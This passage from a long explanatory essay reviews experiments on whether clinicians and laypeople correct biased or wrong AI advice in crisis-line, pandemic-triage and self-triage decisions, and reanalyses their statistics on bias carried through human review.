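The trial without AI also always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later ones. This probably mattered little for high-status jobs, since participants who got neutral advice in a later trial chose a White majority 48.8% of the time, almost the same as without AI. For low-status jobs, the two figures differed more (53.7% and 41.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

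Reviewers don't always pass on all of a model's bias. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people who judged applicants with the help of a biased model consistently made fairer decisions than the model did alone.

Estimating the share precisely takes a large experiment. Suppose each group of nurses makes 720 decisions (90 nurses with eight cases each) and rates about half of the patients as urgent. Even if every decision is statistically independent, the difference between the unaided and reviewed disparities has a margin of error of about ±10 points. That difference was itself 10 points in the example with a share of 50%, so the true share could be anywhere from about 0% to 100%. Narrowing this to between 30% and 70% would take about 4,800 decisions in each group.

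### Police or medical help

Adam and colleagues ran an experiment with every part of this design, and they also varied how the AI worded its advice. Between May and December 2021, they recruited 438 clinicians by emailing staff and residents at hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university email lists. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in mental health emergencies, and decided whether to send medical help or the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. A wrong choice could put a harmless man at risk from the police or the medical team at risk from a violent man.

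The researchers randomly described each man as Caucasian or African-American, and either identified him as Muslim or didn't mention religion. The advice came from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They biased one version by training it on 2,000 short sentences, so that it advised calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. An unbiased version advised calling the police equally often for each group.

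Some participants saw the advice as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw the same output as a flag for risk of violence, or saw no flag when the recommendation would have been medical help. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, but this hardly matters here because participants saw only its one-line advice.

The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. The race columns compare African-American with Caucasian men, and the religion columns compare Muslim men with men whose religion the summary did not mention. A ratio of 1 means no disparity, and a ratio above 1 means participants called the police more often for the African-American or Muslim men. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, which are roughly the ranges of values compatible with the data. The first column also gives the number of clinicians, followed by the number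 of non-experts.

| Advice | Clinicians: race | Clinicians: religion | Non-experts: race | Non-experts: religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (102, 108) | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) |
| Unbiased recommendation (87, 114) | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 0.89 (0.66–1.20) | 1.07 (0.79–1.46) |
| Biased recommendation (90, 103) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) |
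| Unbiased flag (80, 94) | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.14 (0.82–1.58) | 0.78 (0.56–1.10) |
| Biased flag (79, 97) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant disparity. With biased recommendations, both groups showed significant disparities for race and religion, and clinical experience did not visibly reduce them. With biased flags, all four ratios were close enough to 1 to be compatible with no disparity.

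These odds ratios can't show what share of the bias reviewers pass on, because the same ratio can correspond to different gaps in percentage points. If clinicians called the police for 30% of Caucasian men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 40% of African-American men, a gap of 10 points. If the rate for Caucasian men were 10%, the same ratio would mean about 15% for African-American men, a gap of 5 points. *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* warns that odds ratios can mislead in calculations that add and subtract risks, especially when the outcome is common. Adam and colleagues have published their anonymized data, so a later analysis could use the percentages instead.

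They also estimated how closely participants followed the AI. Here the odds ratio compares how often participants called the police when the AI's output pointed to the police with how often they did so when it did not:

| Advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased recommendation | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) |
| Biased recommendation | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) |
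| Unbiased flag | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) |
| Biased flag | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

Clinicians followed biased recommendations about as much as unbiased ones and gave no sign of noticing the bias. According to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, nobody had told the participants the AI could be biased.

### Do flags preserve unbiased decisions?

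Adam and colleagues conclude that flags allowed participants to keep their original, unbiased decision-making, because the disparities were statistically significant with biased recommendations but not with biased flags. *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) explains why that contrast doesn't show that the wording made a difference. Suppose one group has a disparity of 10 points and another has 6, each with a margin of error of 8. Only the first disparity is significant, but the difference between the two is 4 points with a margin of error of about 11, so that difference isn't significant.

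The right test compares the two groups directly. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, explain how to do this from published results. Take the logarithms of the two odds ratios and let *E*₁ and *E*₂ stand for them. The standard error of each is the width of its 95% interval, also in logarithms, divided by 3.92. Then

*z* = (*E*₁ − *E*₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

and a *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. Altman and Bland illustrate the method with trials of hormone replacement therapy, which significantly reduced fractures in younger women but not in older ones. The *z* for the difference was only −1.24, so there was no good evidence that the therapy worked better in the younger women.

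Among clinicians, the odds ratio for race is 1.54 with biased recommendations and 1.12 with biased flags. The logarithms are 0.432 (standard error 0.192) and 0.113 (standard error 0.198). They differ by 0.319, and the standard error of that difference is 0.276, which gives a *z* of about 1.2. If the wording had no effect on racial disparity, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

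For clinicians and religion, the odds ratios are 1.49 and 0.79, and *z* is about 2.2. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Non-experts show the same pattern, with a *z* of about 1.8 for race and 3.0 for religion. Pooling clinicians and non-experts raises the *z* for race to about 2.1. So flags probably led to smaller disparities than recommendations, but the evidence is much stronger for religion than for race, and it is weak for race among clinicians.

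The finding that biased recommendations do harm holds up better when checked with the same method. The groups that got biased recommendations can be compared with the unaided groups and with the groups that got unbiased recommendations, for both race and religion and for both kinds of participant, which makes eight comparisons. The disparity was larger with biased recommendations in all eight, and significantly larger in six.

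"Preserve" is also a stronger claim than "reduce". The interval for clinicians with biased flags runs up to 1.65 for race, above the 1.54 they showed with biased recommendations, so the data can't rule out that flags passed on just as much racial bias. Adam was more cautious when he told MIT EECS that different framing could limit the harm "though not necessarily" eliminate it.

The wording clearly affected whether people followed the advice. A direct comparison of the ratios for following biased advice gives a *z* of about 3.8 for clinicians and 5.2 for non-experts. But this suggests that the flags may have passed on little bias because people mostly ignored them, which would also keep the flags from helping patients. Non-experts did not significantly follow even the unbiased flags.

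Clinicians are the more interesting case because they seem to have followed the unbiased flags and disregarded the biased ones, which is what a hospital wants from human review. But the direct comparison leaves this in doubt, with a *z* of about 1.95, right at the threshold for significance. The number of flags could also explain the difference. The biased model pointed to the police more often overall, and Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call the police that often. If so, they might not have resisted a model that was just as biased but raised fewer flags. A cleaner experiment would hold the total number of flags constant, for example by having the unbiased model flag half of all the men and the biased one flag 60% of African-American men and 40% of Caucasian men.

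Good advice may also help less when it is less directive. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians got either a recommended treatment, a list of options to consider or a list of options to avoid. Compared with unaided clinicians, the odds of a good decision were 1.69 times as high with a recommended treatment, 1.08 times with options to consider and 0.81 times with options to avoid. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the type of advice had a significant effect overall. The experiment measured the quality of decisions, not disparities between groups, so it doesn't contradict Adam and colleagues. But it is a reason for hospitals not to choose flags based on their fairness results alone.

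### From a fictitious hotline to a triage desk

The summaries stated each man's race and mentioned religion in phrases such as "he is a practicing Muslim". Adam and colleagues acknowledge that these explicit cues may not have triggered implicit biases, and that a name, an accent or a picture might produce larger disparities. The unaided participants may therefore look fairer than they would be with real patients. Subtler cues could also change how people respond to the advice. Someone who reads "African-American" just above a recommendation to call the police might notice the connection, which may be harder to spot when only a name suggests the man's race.

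The religion results are also hard to interpret because the comparison was with men whose religion wasn't mentioned. Part of any disparity could come from mentioning a religion at all, much as the line about speaking English shifted the advice in Aljohani and colleagues' audit. But this can't easily explain why the disparity changed with the type of advice, since every group read the same kind of summaries.

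The participants worked online, so they couldn't question a caller, see the patient or call a colleague, all of which might help a nurse correct bad advice. They also had no patients queuing and no one pressing them to agree with the software. It's hard to say which of these differences matters more, so the results could overstate or understate what would happen in a hospital.

Choosing between police and medical help is also only partly a medical decision. Adam and colleagues compare it to deciding whether to restrain a patient or call hospital guards, which seems fair. It is less like choosing among the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index, where a nurse can check the advice against vital signs and a written procedure. The biased advice in the experiment also called for a drastic step, and a participant who doubted it could send medical help instead. In undertriage, the biased advice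 is to do less, and a nurse who accepts it may not feel that she has done anything.

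## What simulated and trial triage decisions show

Sending medical help to one man on the fictitious hotline did not reduce the help available to the next. Three Dutch studies instead simulated triage in a pandemic, where a hospital is running out of beds and each decision limits what is left for other patients. One of these studies gave some participants biased advice.

### Sixteen patients and nine beds

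Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) describe the simulation in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. The participant plays the doctor on duty in an emergency unit under "code black", when Dutch hospitals can no longer give everyone the usual care. Each patient appears as a card with a colored dot for symptom severity, a fitness rating, age, gender, marital status, profession, a computer-generated face and a short life story.

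The participant sends each patient to intensive care, to a hospital ward or home. There are three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, with no limit on home treatment. Sixteen patients arrive quickly and at irregular intervals, and they get sicker while they wait. Some may die before the participant decides where to send them.

Participants also receive a simplified version of the Dutch guidelines for such a crisis, which allow some non-medical considerations. For instance, a health worker who caught the virus on duty has priority over a similar patient who didn't. But guidelines can't settle every case. If they give priority to both youth and fitness, participants still have to use their own judgment to choose between a fit 70-year-old and an unfit 40-year-old.

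The researchers tried three ways of dividing the work:

- **Advice:** the AI shows statistics about similar patients and recommends a level of care, and the person decides about every patient.
- **Shared work:** the AI triages some patients and leaves the others to the person.
- **Prior instruction:** the person answers questions about their values beforehand, and the AI then triages everyone while the person watches.

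Only the advice arrangement involves human review in the sense that a person makes or approves each decision. The other two are still relevant because a department short of time may be tempted to move towards them.

### What health professionals did with the advice

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, seven health professionals tested these arrangements in November 2020, after triaging a set of patients alone. Six tried all three, but technical problems kept the seventh from trying shared work. Four had experience of triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in a hospital. They thought aloud during the task, and the researchers interviewed them about it. With so few people and no count of changed decisions, the study can show how reviewers reason but not how often they make mistakes.

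The professionals took advice that matched their own opinion as confirmation, and many took conflicting advice as a sign to change their decision. They assumed the AI represented what doctors in general would do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best."

The researchers had built the advice from the choices of ten non-experts, not other doctors. The non-experts had assigned care to the same patients, but with no limit on beds. So the professionals were deferring to people who had less medical knowledge and had answered an easier question.

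Some of the changes may have been improvements, since nobody had planted a bias in the advice. But the reason the professionals gave for changing their minds depended on where they thought the advice came from, not on anything they had noticed about the patient, so it would have applied equally to biased advice.

Overall, the participants reported adequate control over the process when working with AI advice, and five of the seven ranked that arrangement first. They liked being the ones who decided, even though many of them were changing their decisions to match the AI's.

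When the professionals shared the work with the AI, they all valued being able to take patients back from it, but most found it hard to keep an overview because the AI's patients were filling the same beds as their own. Two left patients with the AI without reading its explanations because reading them took too long. Another left patients with the AI to get them care sooner. This is sensible when people get sicker as they wait, but it means that nobody reviews those patients.

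Prior instruction, in which professionals instructed the AI beforehand, was the least popular arrangement. The professionals couldn't overrule the AI, didn't feel responsible for its decisions, and often lacked the motivation to supervise it. The researchers had hoped that people would study the AI's explanations and improve their instructions, but one professional said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients.

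Everyone went through the arrangements in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have influenced these opinions. But the professionals gave the stress of the simulation, including the time pressure and the shortage of beds, an average of 76 out of 100 for how closely it matched what they would expect in reality.

### Sound advice against biased advice

Van der Stigchel and colleagues used the advice arrangement to test directly whether participants would neutralize bias in the AI's advice. The AI gave sound advice in one condition and biased advice in the other. The data suggest that people "may not be sufficiently in control" to neutralize the bias, though the researchers call their study exploratory.

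In an earlier master's thesis at Radboud University, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (January 2021), van der Stigchel concluded more definitely that participants were "not resilient" to the AI's bias. The thesis and the journal article appear to report the same experiment, since both compare a biased with an unbiased AI in pandemic triage and the three thesis advisers are the article's co-authors. The two are therefore better treated as one piece of evidence, and the article's more cautious wording is safer to repeat.

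Even the firmer wording does not specify how much of the bias remained in the decisions, because people who failed to neutralize it could have removed none of it or half of it. A hospital would want to know how much was removed, because a review that halves the bias may be worth having while the developer fixes the software.

It also matters why people failed. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggest that they may be unable to detect the bias, in which case training might help. But someone who suspects that the AI favors married patients could also make biased decisions because they have no time to do anything about it, and training would do little to change that.

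According to the thesis, the AI gave no explanations for its advice. Adding them might not have solved the problem, because the seven professionals had explanations for the advice and said they were too pressed for time to process them.

### Three ways to measure control

People who call for human review often want "meaningful human control", which means that the system responds to a person's reasons and that the person can answer for the result. This is hard to test, so Van den Bosch and colleagues split it into three components that they could measure:

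- **Subjective control** is whether people feel in control. The researchers asked them in a questionnaire, then showed them four of their decisions again and asked how content they were with each.
- **Normative control** is whether the decisions follow the guidelines. An expert with over 20 years' experience as an ambulance nurse judged beforehand which choices would comply for each patient.
- **Moral control** is whether the decisions match the person's own values. Participants had stated whether a patient's age, gender, marital status and profession should count when beds are scarce, and in which direction.

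Twenty-one people with no medical background took part in February 2021, when many in the Netherlands feared a real code black. They first triaged 16 patients alone, as a baseline, and then 16 more under each arrangement, in random order. The researchers warned them that the AI's advice might contain errors, but did not deliberately bias the advice.

The table shows the results for normative control, moral control and survival. The moral score runs from −1 (every decision goes against the person's values) to +1 (every decision agrees with them).

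| Who decides | Compliance with guidelines | Mean moral score | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | −0.02 | Baseline |
| Person with AI advice | Higher than alone | 0.12 | More than alone |
| Person and AI share the work | Highest | −0.22 | More than alone |
| AI with prior instruction | No significant difference from alone | −0.14 | No significant difference from alone |

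The amount of control participants reported did not differ significantly between the four conditions, even though people made every decision in two of them and none in another. Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that participants could exercise more control when the AI advised them or shared the work, but they base this on what participants did, not on how much control they reported.

A test with about 20 people can easily miss a real difference. The questionnaire was also imperfect, because someone who had only watched the AI could agree with one of its statements, that care had been well distributed. Still, this result and the interviews with the professionals both suggest that a hospital shouldn't judge its review process by asking nurses whether they feel in charge.

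Overall, participants' decisions complied with the guidelines 54% of the time. This figure makes their decisions look worse than they were, because the expert judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left. A participant who kept the last intensive-care bed free for someone sicker could be marked as non-compliant.

Compliance was better under advice and shared work, which van den Bosch and colleagues attribute to the person having the final word, either directly or by dividing up the patients. That explanation fits advice better than shared work, where compliance was highest even though the AI made the final decision for some patients. Perhaps the AI handled the routine cases well and left people more time for the others. Some arrangements may also have had easier patients. Each was always tested with its own set of 16, although the researchers made the four sets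 similar.

The moral scores were all close to zero and did not differ significantly between conditions. Under prior instruction, the score was slightly negative even though the researchers had programmed the AI with each participant's stated preferences, which suggests a problem with the measure. It added a point when a favored patient went to intensive care and subtracted one when a favored patient went home, but with nine beds for 16 patients, many had to go home regardless of participants' values. The near-zero scores are therefore weak evidence that people's values had no influence on their decisions. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame the questionnaire, which they think was too blunt to capture what people valued.

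### When the person is the source of the bias

The way the AI used these preferences suggests a deeper problem with moral control. It gave patients 1, 2 or 3 points for mild, moderate or severe symptoms. It then scored their fitness, age, profession, gender and marital status from −1 to 1 each, and added the average of those five scores to the symptom points. A result of 3 or more meant intensive care, from 2 up to 3 meant a ward bed, and anything lower meant home.

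In an example from Van den Bosch and colleagues, a participant favors older patients, women, married people and care workers. A single, 28-year-old male librarian has moderate symptoms and low fitness. His five characteristics add up to −4, so his score is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and the AI sends him home. For a married woman who is otherwise identical, the characteristics add up to 0, so her score is 2 and she gets a ward bed if one is free.

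These two patients are equally ill, so the AI's decisions are biased in the sense used here. But the bias came from the person and the AI applied it accurately, which would count as a success by the measure of moral control. Meaningful human control can make someone answerable for a decision even if the decision is unfair.

The rules for sharing the work might not bring the librarian to a person's attention either. The AI referred a patient to the person when a shortage forced it to give less care than it would otherwise have assigned, or when several patients had scores within half a point of each other. The AI would assign the librarian home treatment even without a shortage, so the first rule does not apply to him. Unless another patient with a similar score is waiting, the AI sends him home without human review. An arrangement can therefore produce the best overall compliance and still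 leave the reviewer unaware of a patient harmed by the bias.

### When people ignored wrong advice

Other experiments suggest that people judge more independently of AI advice. In March 2024, Kopka, Wang and colleagues recruited 600 people in Germany without professional medical training for *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025). Each read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that assesses symptoms, and chose again.

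Among people who started with the right answer and then got wrong advice, 21 of 29 (72%) kept their answer after seeing Ada's advice, and 22 of 36 (61%) did so after seeing ChatGPT's. Kopka and colleagues write that people often ignored wrong advice, especially from ChatGPT. But in these counts, people ignored wrong advice more often when it came from Ada, though a gap this size could easily be chance.

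These figures call for some caution because others from the same breakdown are inconsistent. The paper reports that 170 people started out wrong and then got correct advice from Ada. But 53.2% of the 301 people in that group started out right, which leaves only about 141 who started out wrong.

Resistance to wrong advice is also less impressive if people resist all advice. In the Ada group, 73% kept their first answer, and in the ChatGPT group 83% did. Some of them will have kept a right answer because it was their first one, without spotting an error in the advice. The same habit stops people from benefiting from good advice. Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, which Kopka and colleagues say is still below the app's own accuracy. ChatGPT's advice left accuracy almost unchanged.

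The wrong advice was not biased against any group either. If it had been, a substantial part of the bias would probably have affected people's decisions, because between 28% and 39% of those who started with the right answer abandoned it when the advice contradicted it. If an app made all its errors on patients from one group, roughly a third of the people who would have judged those patients correctly would judge them wrongly, and patients outside that group would not be harmed in this way.

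The chest-pain trial described earlier bears on bias more directly, because the patient's race and sex varied. It can help show whether ordinary AI advice leads doctors to treat patients differently by race or sex. But if the advice treats patients alike, doctors who simply follow it will too, so their decisions don't show whether they would correct unfair advice.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference is the kind of error in the advice. People in the self-triage trial could notice wrong advice because it contradicted an answer they already had. A bias that appears only as a pattern across patients gives no such signal, and one round of the pandemic simulation is too short to reveal much of a pattern. Suppose half of the 16 patients in a round belong to the disfavored group and the AI rates a quarter of that group too low. That is two patients, and someone busy finding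 beds would have to be very alert to see a pattern in them.

Medical training does not seem to reliably stop people from following AI advice. The laypeople in the self-triage trial mostly kept their own answers, while many of the seven health professionals changed theirs. In the hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues, biased recommendations affected clinicians as well as non-experts.

Knowledge of the particular case may matter more. Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people, and those who had once had similar symptoms tended to keep their first opinion, while those who were unsure looked for more information. *How large language model-powered conversational agents influence decision making* reports another experiment, with 49 laypeople, in which the less confident participants were more influenced by a language model's triage advice. Participants in the pandemic simulation had no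 experience of the fictitious outbreak to rely on. They also had no way to check survival statistics, much like the physicians to whom Laxar and colleagues showed computed survival estimates.

Time pressure is another possible explanation. The self-triage participants had one case and no queue, and the whole survey took about four minutes, whereas patients in the pandemic simulation deteriorated while the doctor was thinking. But time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because biased recommendations also swayed the hotline participants, who had no queue.

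When people saw the advice may also have mattered. In the self-triage and chest-pain trials, people gave an answer before they saw any advice. In the pandemic simulation, the advice appeared with the patient's information, so it could shape a person's first opinion. Someone who has already chosen an answer can compare the advice with it, but they may also defend a wrong answer just because it is theirs.

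Finally, people in the self-triage trial could deal with doubt safely by choosing more urgent care. Some of the people whom Kopka and colleagues interviewed did this when the advice conflicted with what they believed. ChatGPT's advice had a similar effect in the trial, where 39 people raised the urgency and 11 lowered it. Among people whose case needed only self-care, the share who recognized this fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. For one person at home, that may mean an unnecessary appointment. Under code black, a doctor who gives an intensive-care bed to a doubtful case takes it from someone else, so caution can't protect every patient whom the advice rated too low.

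These explanations are hard to separate because the studies differ in several respects at once. Researchers could use the pandemic simulation to test some of them by giving everyone the same biased advice, having half of the participants decide before seeing it, and slowing the arrival of patients for half of each group. If slower arrivals reduced the disparity and deciding first did not, a hospital would do better to hire another triage nurse than to redesign the screen.

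## Why reviewers miss biased advice

If patients arrived more slowly, a nurse would have more time for each one, but she would still see them one at a time and may never see enough of them to notice a bias.

### What one nurse can see

Suppose the AI undertriages 15% of urgent patients in group A and 10% of urgent patients in group B. The standard formula for the number of urgent patients needed in each group to detect this gap is

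*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²,

where *a* and *b* are the two undertriage rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does exist. With rates of 15% and 10%, *n* is about 680.

A nurse who sees 60 patients a shift, 10% of them urgent, sees six urgent patients. If 30% of those belong to group A, that is 1.8 per shift, and she needs about 380 shifts to see 680 of them. She will see far more urgent patients from group B in that time, and using all of them in the comparison would reduce the total to about 290 shifts, which is still well over a year of full-time work. These figures are illustrative but not extreme. A five-point gap would matter a great deal to the patients in group A.

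Her memory of the AI's mistakes would probably mislead her. In ten shifts, the AI would undertriage about three urgent patients from group A and four from group B, because group B is larger. If she thought only about the mistakes, she might wrongly conclude that the AI was harder on group B. To compare the error rates, she would also have to count the urgent patients in each group whom the AI rated correctly, and she is unlikely to remember them.

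She would also need to find out what happened to each patient. Someone sent to the waiting room at level 4 may turn out to have sepsis three hours later, when another nurse is on duty. Unless the hospital tells her about such cases, she can work all 380 shifts and learn almost nothing about the software's errors.

Larger gaps are much easier to find. If the rates were 30% and 10%, the nurse would need only about 60 urgent patients per group, or 33 shifts. Halving the original gap to 2.5 points would nearly quadruple the number needed. So an attentive nurse might notice a large bias within a couple of months, but she could easily miss a moderate one for as long as she has the job.

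A hospital that pooled data from ten such shifts a day would have the 680 patients from group A in 38 days. This supports leaving the search for group patterns to people who look at aggregate data. Gaube and colleagues give a hiring example in which these people and those who check individual applicants also report problems to each other.

The nurse can still reduce a bias she never notices. If she catches half of the undertriaged patients in each group, the rates fall from 15% and 10% to 7.5% and 5%, and the gap between them halves. For this to work, she has to recognize errors in individual cases equally well for both groups.

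### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

Signal detection theory is a way of analyzing judgments that people make on uncertain evidence, such as whether they heard a faint sound or whether a test result indicates disease. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. They separate two things that can go wrong. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The response threshold is how much evidence of a fault the person needs before objecting. (Langer and colleagues call the readiness to object "response bias", which has nothing to do with bias against a group.)

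In the simplest version of the theory, each piece of advice gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. These impressions vary from case to case, but they are stronger on average when the advice really is wrong. Let *d′* be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and let *c* be the threshold above which the reviewer objects. Then

share of wrong advice caught = Φ(*d′* − *c*),
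share of sound advice rejected = Φ(−*c*),

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. The table applies this to 1,000 pieces of advice, 50 of them wrong:

| Reviewer | *d′* | *c* | Wrong advice caught (of 50) | Sound advice rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 25 | 151 |
| Objects more readily | 1 | 0.5 | 35 | 293 |
| Tells right from wrong better | 2 | 1.5 | 35 | 63 |

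The last two reviewers catch the same number of errors, but one of them also rejects 230 more pieces of sound advice. In a hospital where most overrides raise a patient's urgency, those extra rejections would cause a lot of overtriage.

The distinction between sensitivity and threshold helps predict what a remedy will do. Training nurses to recognize how an illness looks in different patients should raise sensitivity, as should giving them information the AI lacks or time to examine the child. Making overrides quicker, or protecting nurses from criticism when they disagree with the software, should lower the threshold. A warning that the AI makes mistakes might do either, depending on whether nurses look more carefully or only become more suspicious.

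Both quantities can also differ between groups. Suppose the nurse catches 65% of the undertriaged patients in group B but only 30% of those in group A, perhaps because she can't question group A patients without an interpreter. The undertriage rate then falls from 10% to 3.5% in group B and from 15% to 10.5% in group A. Review helps patients in both groups, but it widens the gap between them from 5 points to 7.

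Unfairness is harder to detect than inaccuracy because, as Langer and colleagues point out, the reviewer needs a standard of what is fair. If the AI sends a child with appendicitis home, everyone can agree afterwards that it was wrong. But if it rates a child with stomach pain as level 4, the advice may be defensible and unfair only because an otherwise identical child who spoke English would have got level 3. The nurse can ask herself how she would have rated that other child, but she can't check her answer because she never meets them.

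People may also be slow to object when the harm seems small. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), a set of studies of how people perceive discrimination in companies, found that the extent of the harm strongly affected how readily observers reported discrimination, but only slightly affected how well they could detect it. If the same is true in triage, a nurse may suspect that something is wrong but not think that moving a child down one level is serious enough to challenge.

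### When deferring to the AI is reasonable

A high threshold for overruling the AI is sometimes reasonable. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* considers how often doctors who are right 80% of the time could spot the errors of a hypothetical diagnostic system that is right 90% of the time. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the doctor and the AI err independently. Only the AI is right in 18% of cases, and only the doctor in 8%, so when they disagree, the AI is right 69% of the time. A doctor who knows nothing else about the case should defer to it.

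Now suppose the AI is right only 70% of the time for group A, while the doctor is still right 80% of the time. For these patients, only the AI is right in 14% of cases, and only the doctor is right in 24%. When they disagree, the doctor is right 63% of the time and should keep their own decision.

The best policy is therefore to defer to the software for one group of patients and not for the other, but a doctor who has heard only that it is "90% accurate" has no reason to distinguish between them. She will learn to trust the software from her experience with most patients, and will then trust it with the patients for whom it is worst. This can happen even if she is neither careless nor prejudiced.

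Doctors' errors and AI errors are unlikely to be independent. If both learned from the same past decisions, they may be wrong about the same patients, and then the doctor sees no disagreement that would prompt a second look.

### Accepting advice that is visibly wrong

People also accept bad advice when they have enough evidence to reject it. Most experiments on this have tested wrong advice in general, not advice that disadvantages a social group.

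One of the best-known studies is a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) with 27 radiologists. Sánchez appraises it in his review, along with an eye-tracking study of people reading medical images. He reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect or the AI missed a cancer. Radiologists can see the mammogram the whole time, so the advice doesn't replace the evidence. But Sánchez treats findings from simulated reading experiments as signals that need confirmation, because radiologists may behave differently when a real patient is waiting for the result. He also describes a trial in which erroneous advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy.

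In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute made it easier to see when advice contradicted the evidence. They asked 169 psychology students to classify 60 simulated tissue samples, each a square of dark and light cells. If most of the cells were dark, the patient had a fictitious disease, and if most were light, the patient didn't. For half of the students, the colors were reversed. The students practiced beforehand, and Vicente and Matute excluded those who couldn't do the task from the results.

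About half of the students saw a label from a supposed AI above each sample. The label was right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same 40/60 mix of dark and light cells. The first ten labels were all correct, so the students had time to start trusting the AI. On the ten mislabeled samples, students with the AI made an average of 2.21 errors, compared with 0.69 for students without it.

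The AI tripled the students' errors, but they still resisted most of its bad advice. On these samples, students were wrong 6.9% of the time without the AI and 22.1% with it, while the AI was wrong every time. The share of the AI's errors carried through, calculated like the earlier share of bias, is (22.1 − 6.9) / (100 − 6.9), or about 16%. In the hiring experiment, the share of bias carried through was 81% for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only candidates of one group.

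The tasks and participants were very different, so the contrast is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the idea that people resist biased advice when they can see evidence against it. The students could see from the cells that the label was wrong. The hiring participants were choosing between about equally qualified candidates, so nothing in a resume contradicted the recommendation. Biased triage advice about a borderline patient is closer to the hiring case.

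The number of errors also varied widely between students. The standard deviation was 3.17, more than the average, which suggests that many students made few errors or none while others copied the AI much of the time. Students who made more errors also rated the AI as more accurate, but they gave these ratings afterwards, so they may have trusted the AI too much or may not have noticed its mistakes.

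### Keeping the bias after the AI is gone

Vicente and Matute's next experiment, with 199 people, tested whether the AI's influence lasts. One group classified 60 samples with the biased AI and then 25 without it, while the other group worked alone throughout. On the last 25 samples, the people who had used the AI kept making the same kind of error it had made.

This matters for any hospital that plans to rely on its nurses' own judgment if the software turns out to be biased. Switching the software off would stop the biased advice, but some nurses might keep applying the pattern they had learned. This also complicates the test with three groups of nurses described earlier. The unaided group should consist of nurses who have never used the software, because a year of using it may have influenced a nurse's own judgment.

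In later experiments with the same task, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*) tested whether warnings help. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, rather than right 80% of the time, made them less likely to follow its bad advice and reduced the bias they kept afterwards. A general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced the bias they kept. But people who were warned and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it.

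In these experiments, the AI also made different kinds of mistakes, reporting disease in healthy tissue for some participants and missing disease for others. The kind of mistake made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. These results therefore give no evidence that reviewers are more careful about advice that leaves a sick person untreated, even though undertriage is usually the more dangerous error. However, the volunteers were judging colored squares and nobody's health was at stake, so a nurse may worry more about missing an emergency than they did.

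Some evidence of lasting changes comes from real clinicians. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues (2024), in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians intuitively worked out and adopted the model's criteria. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection rate without AI for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. This drop looks more like a loss of skill than an acquired bias, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

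The students in these studies learned to misread a mix of colors, and no one acquired a bias against a group of people. A nurse might learn in the same way to rate certain families lower, but she might also resist, because she would have reasons to object to unequal treatment that don't apply to a wrong rule about cells.

### When outcomes seem to confirm the advice

A reviewer who learns what happens to patients should in principle be able to discover that the advice is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with physicians recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform.

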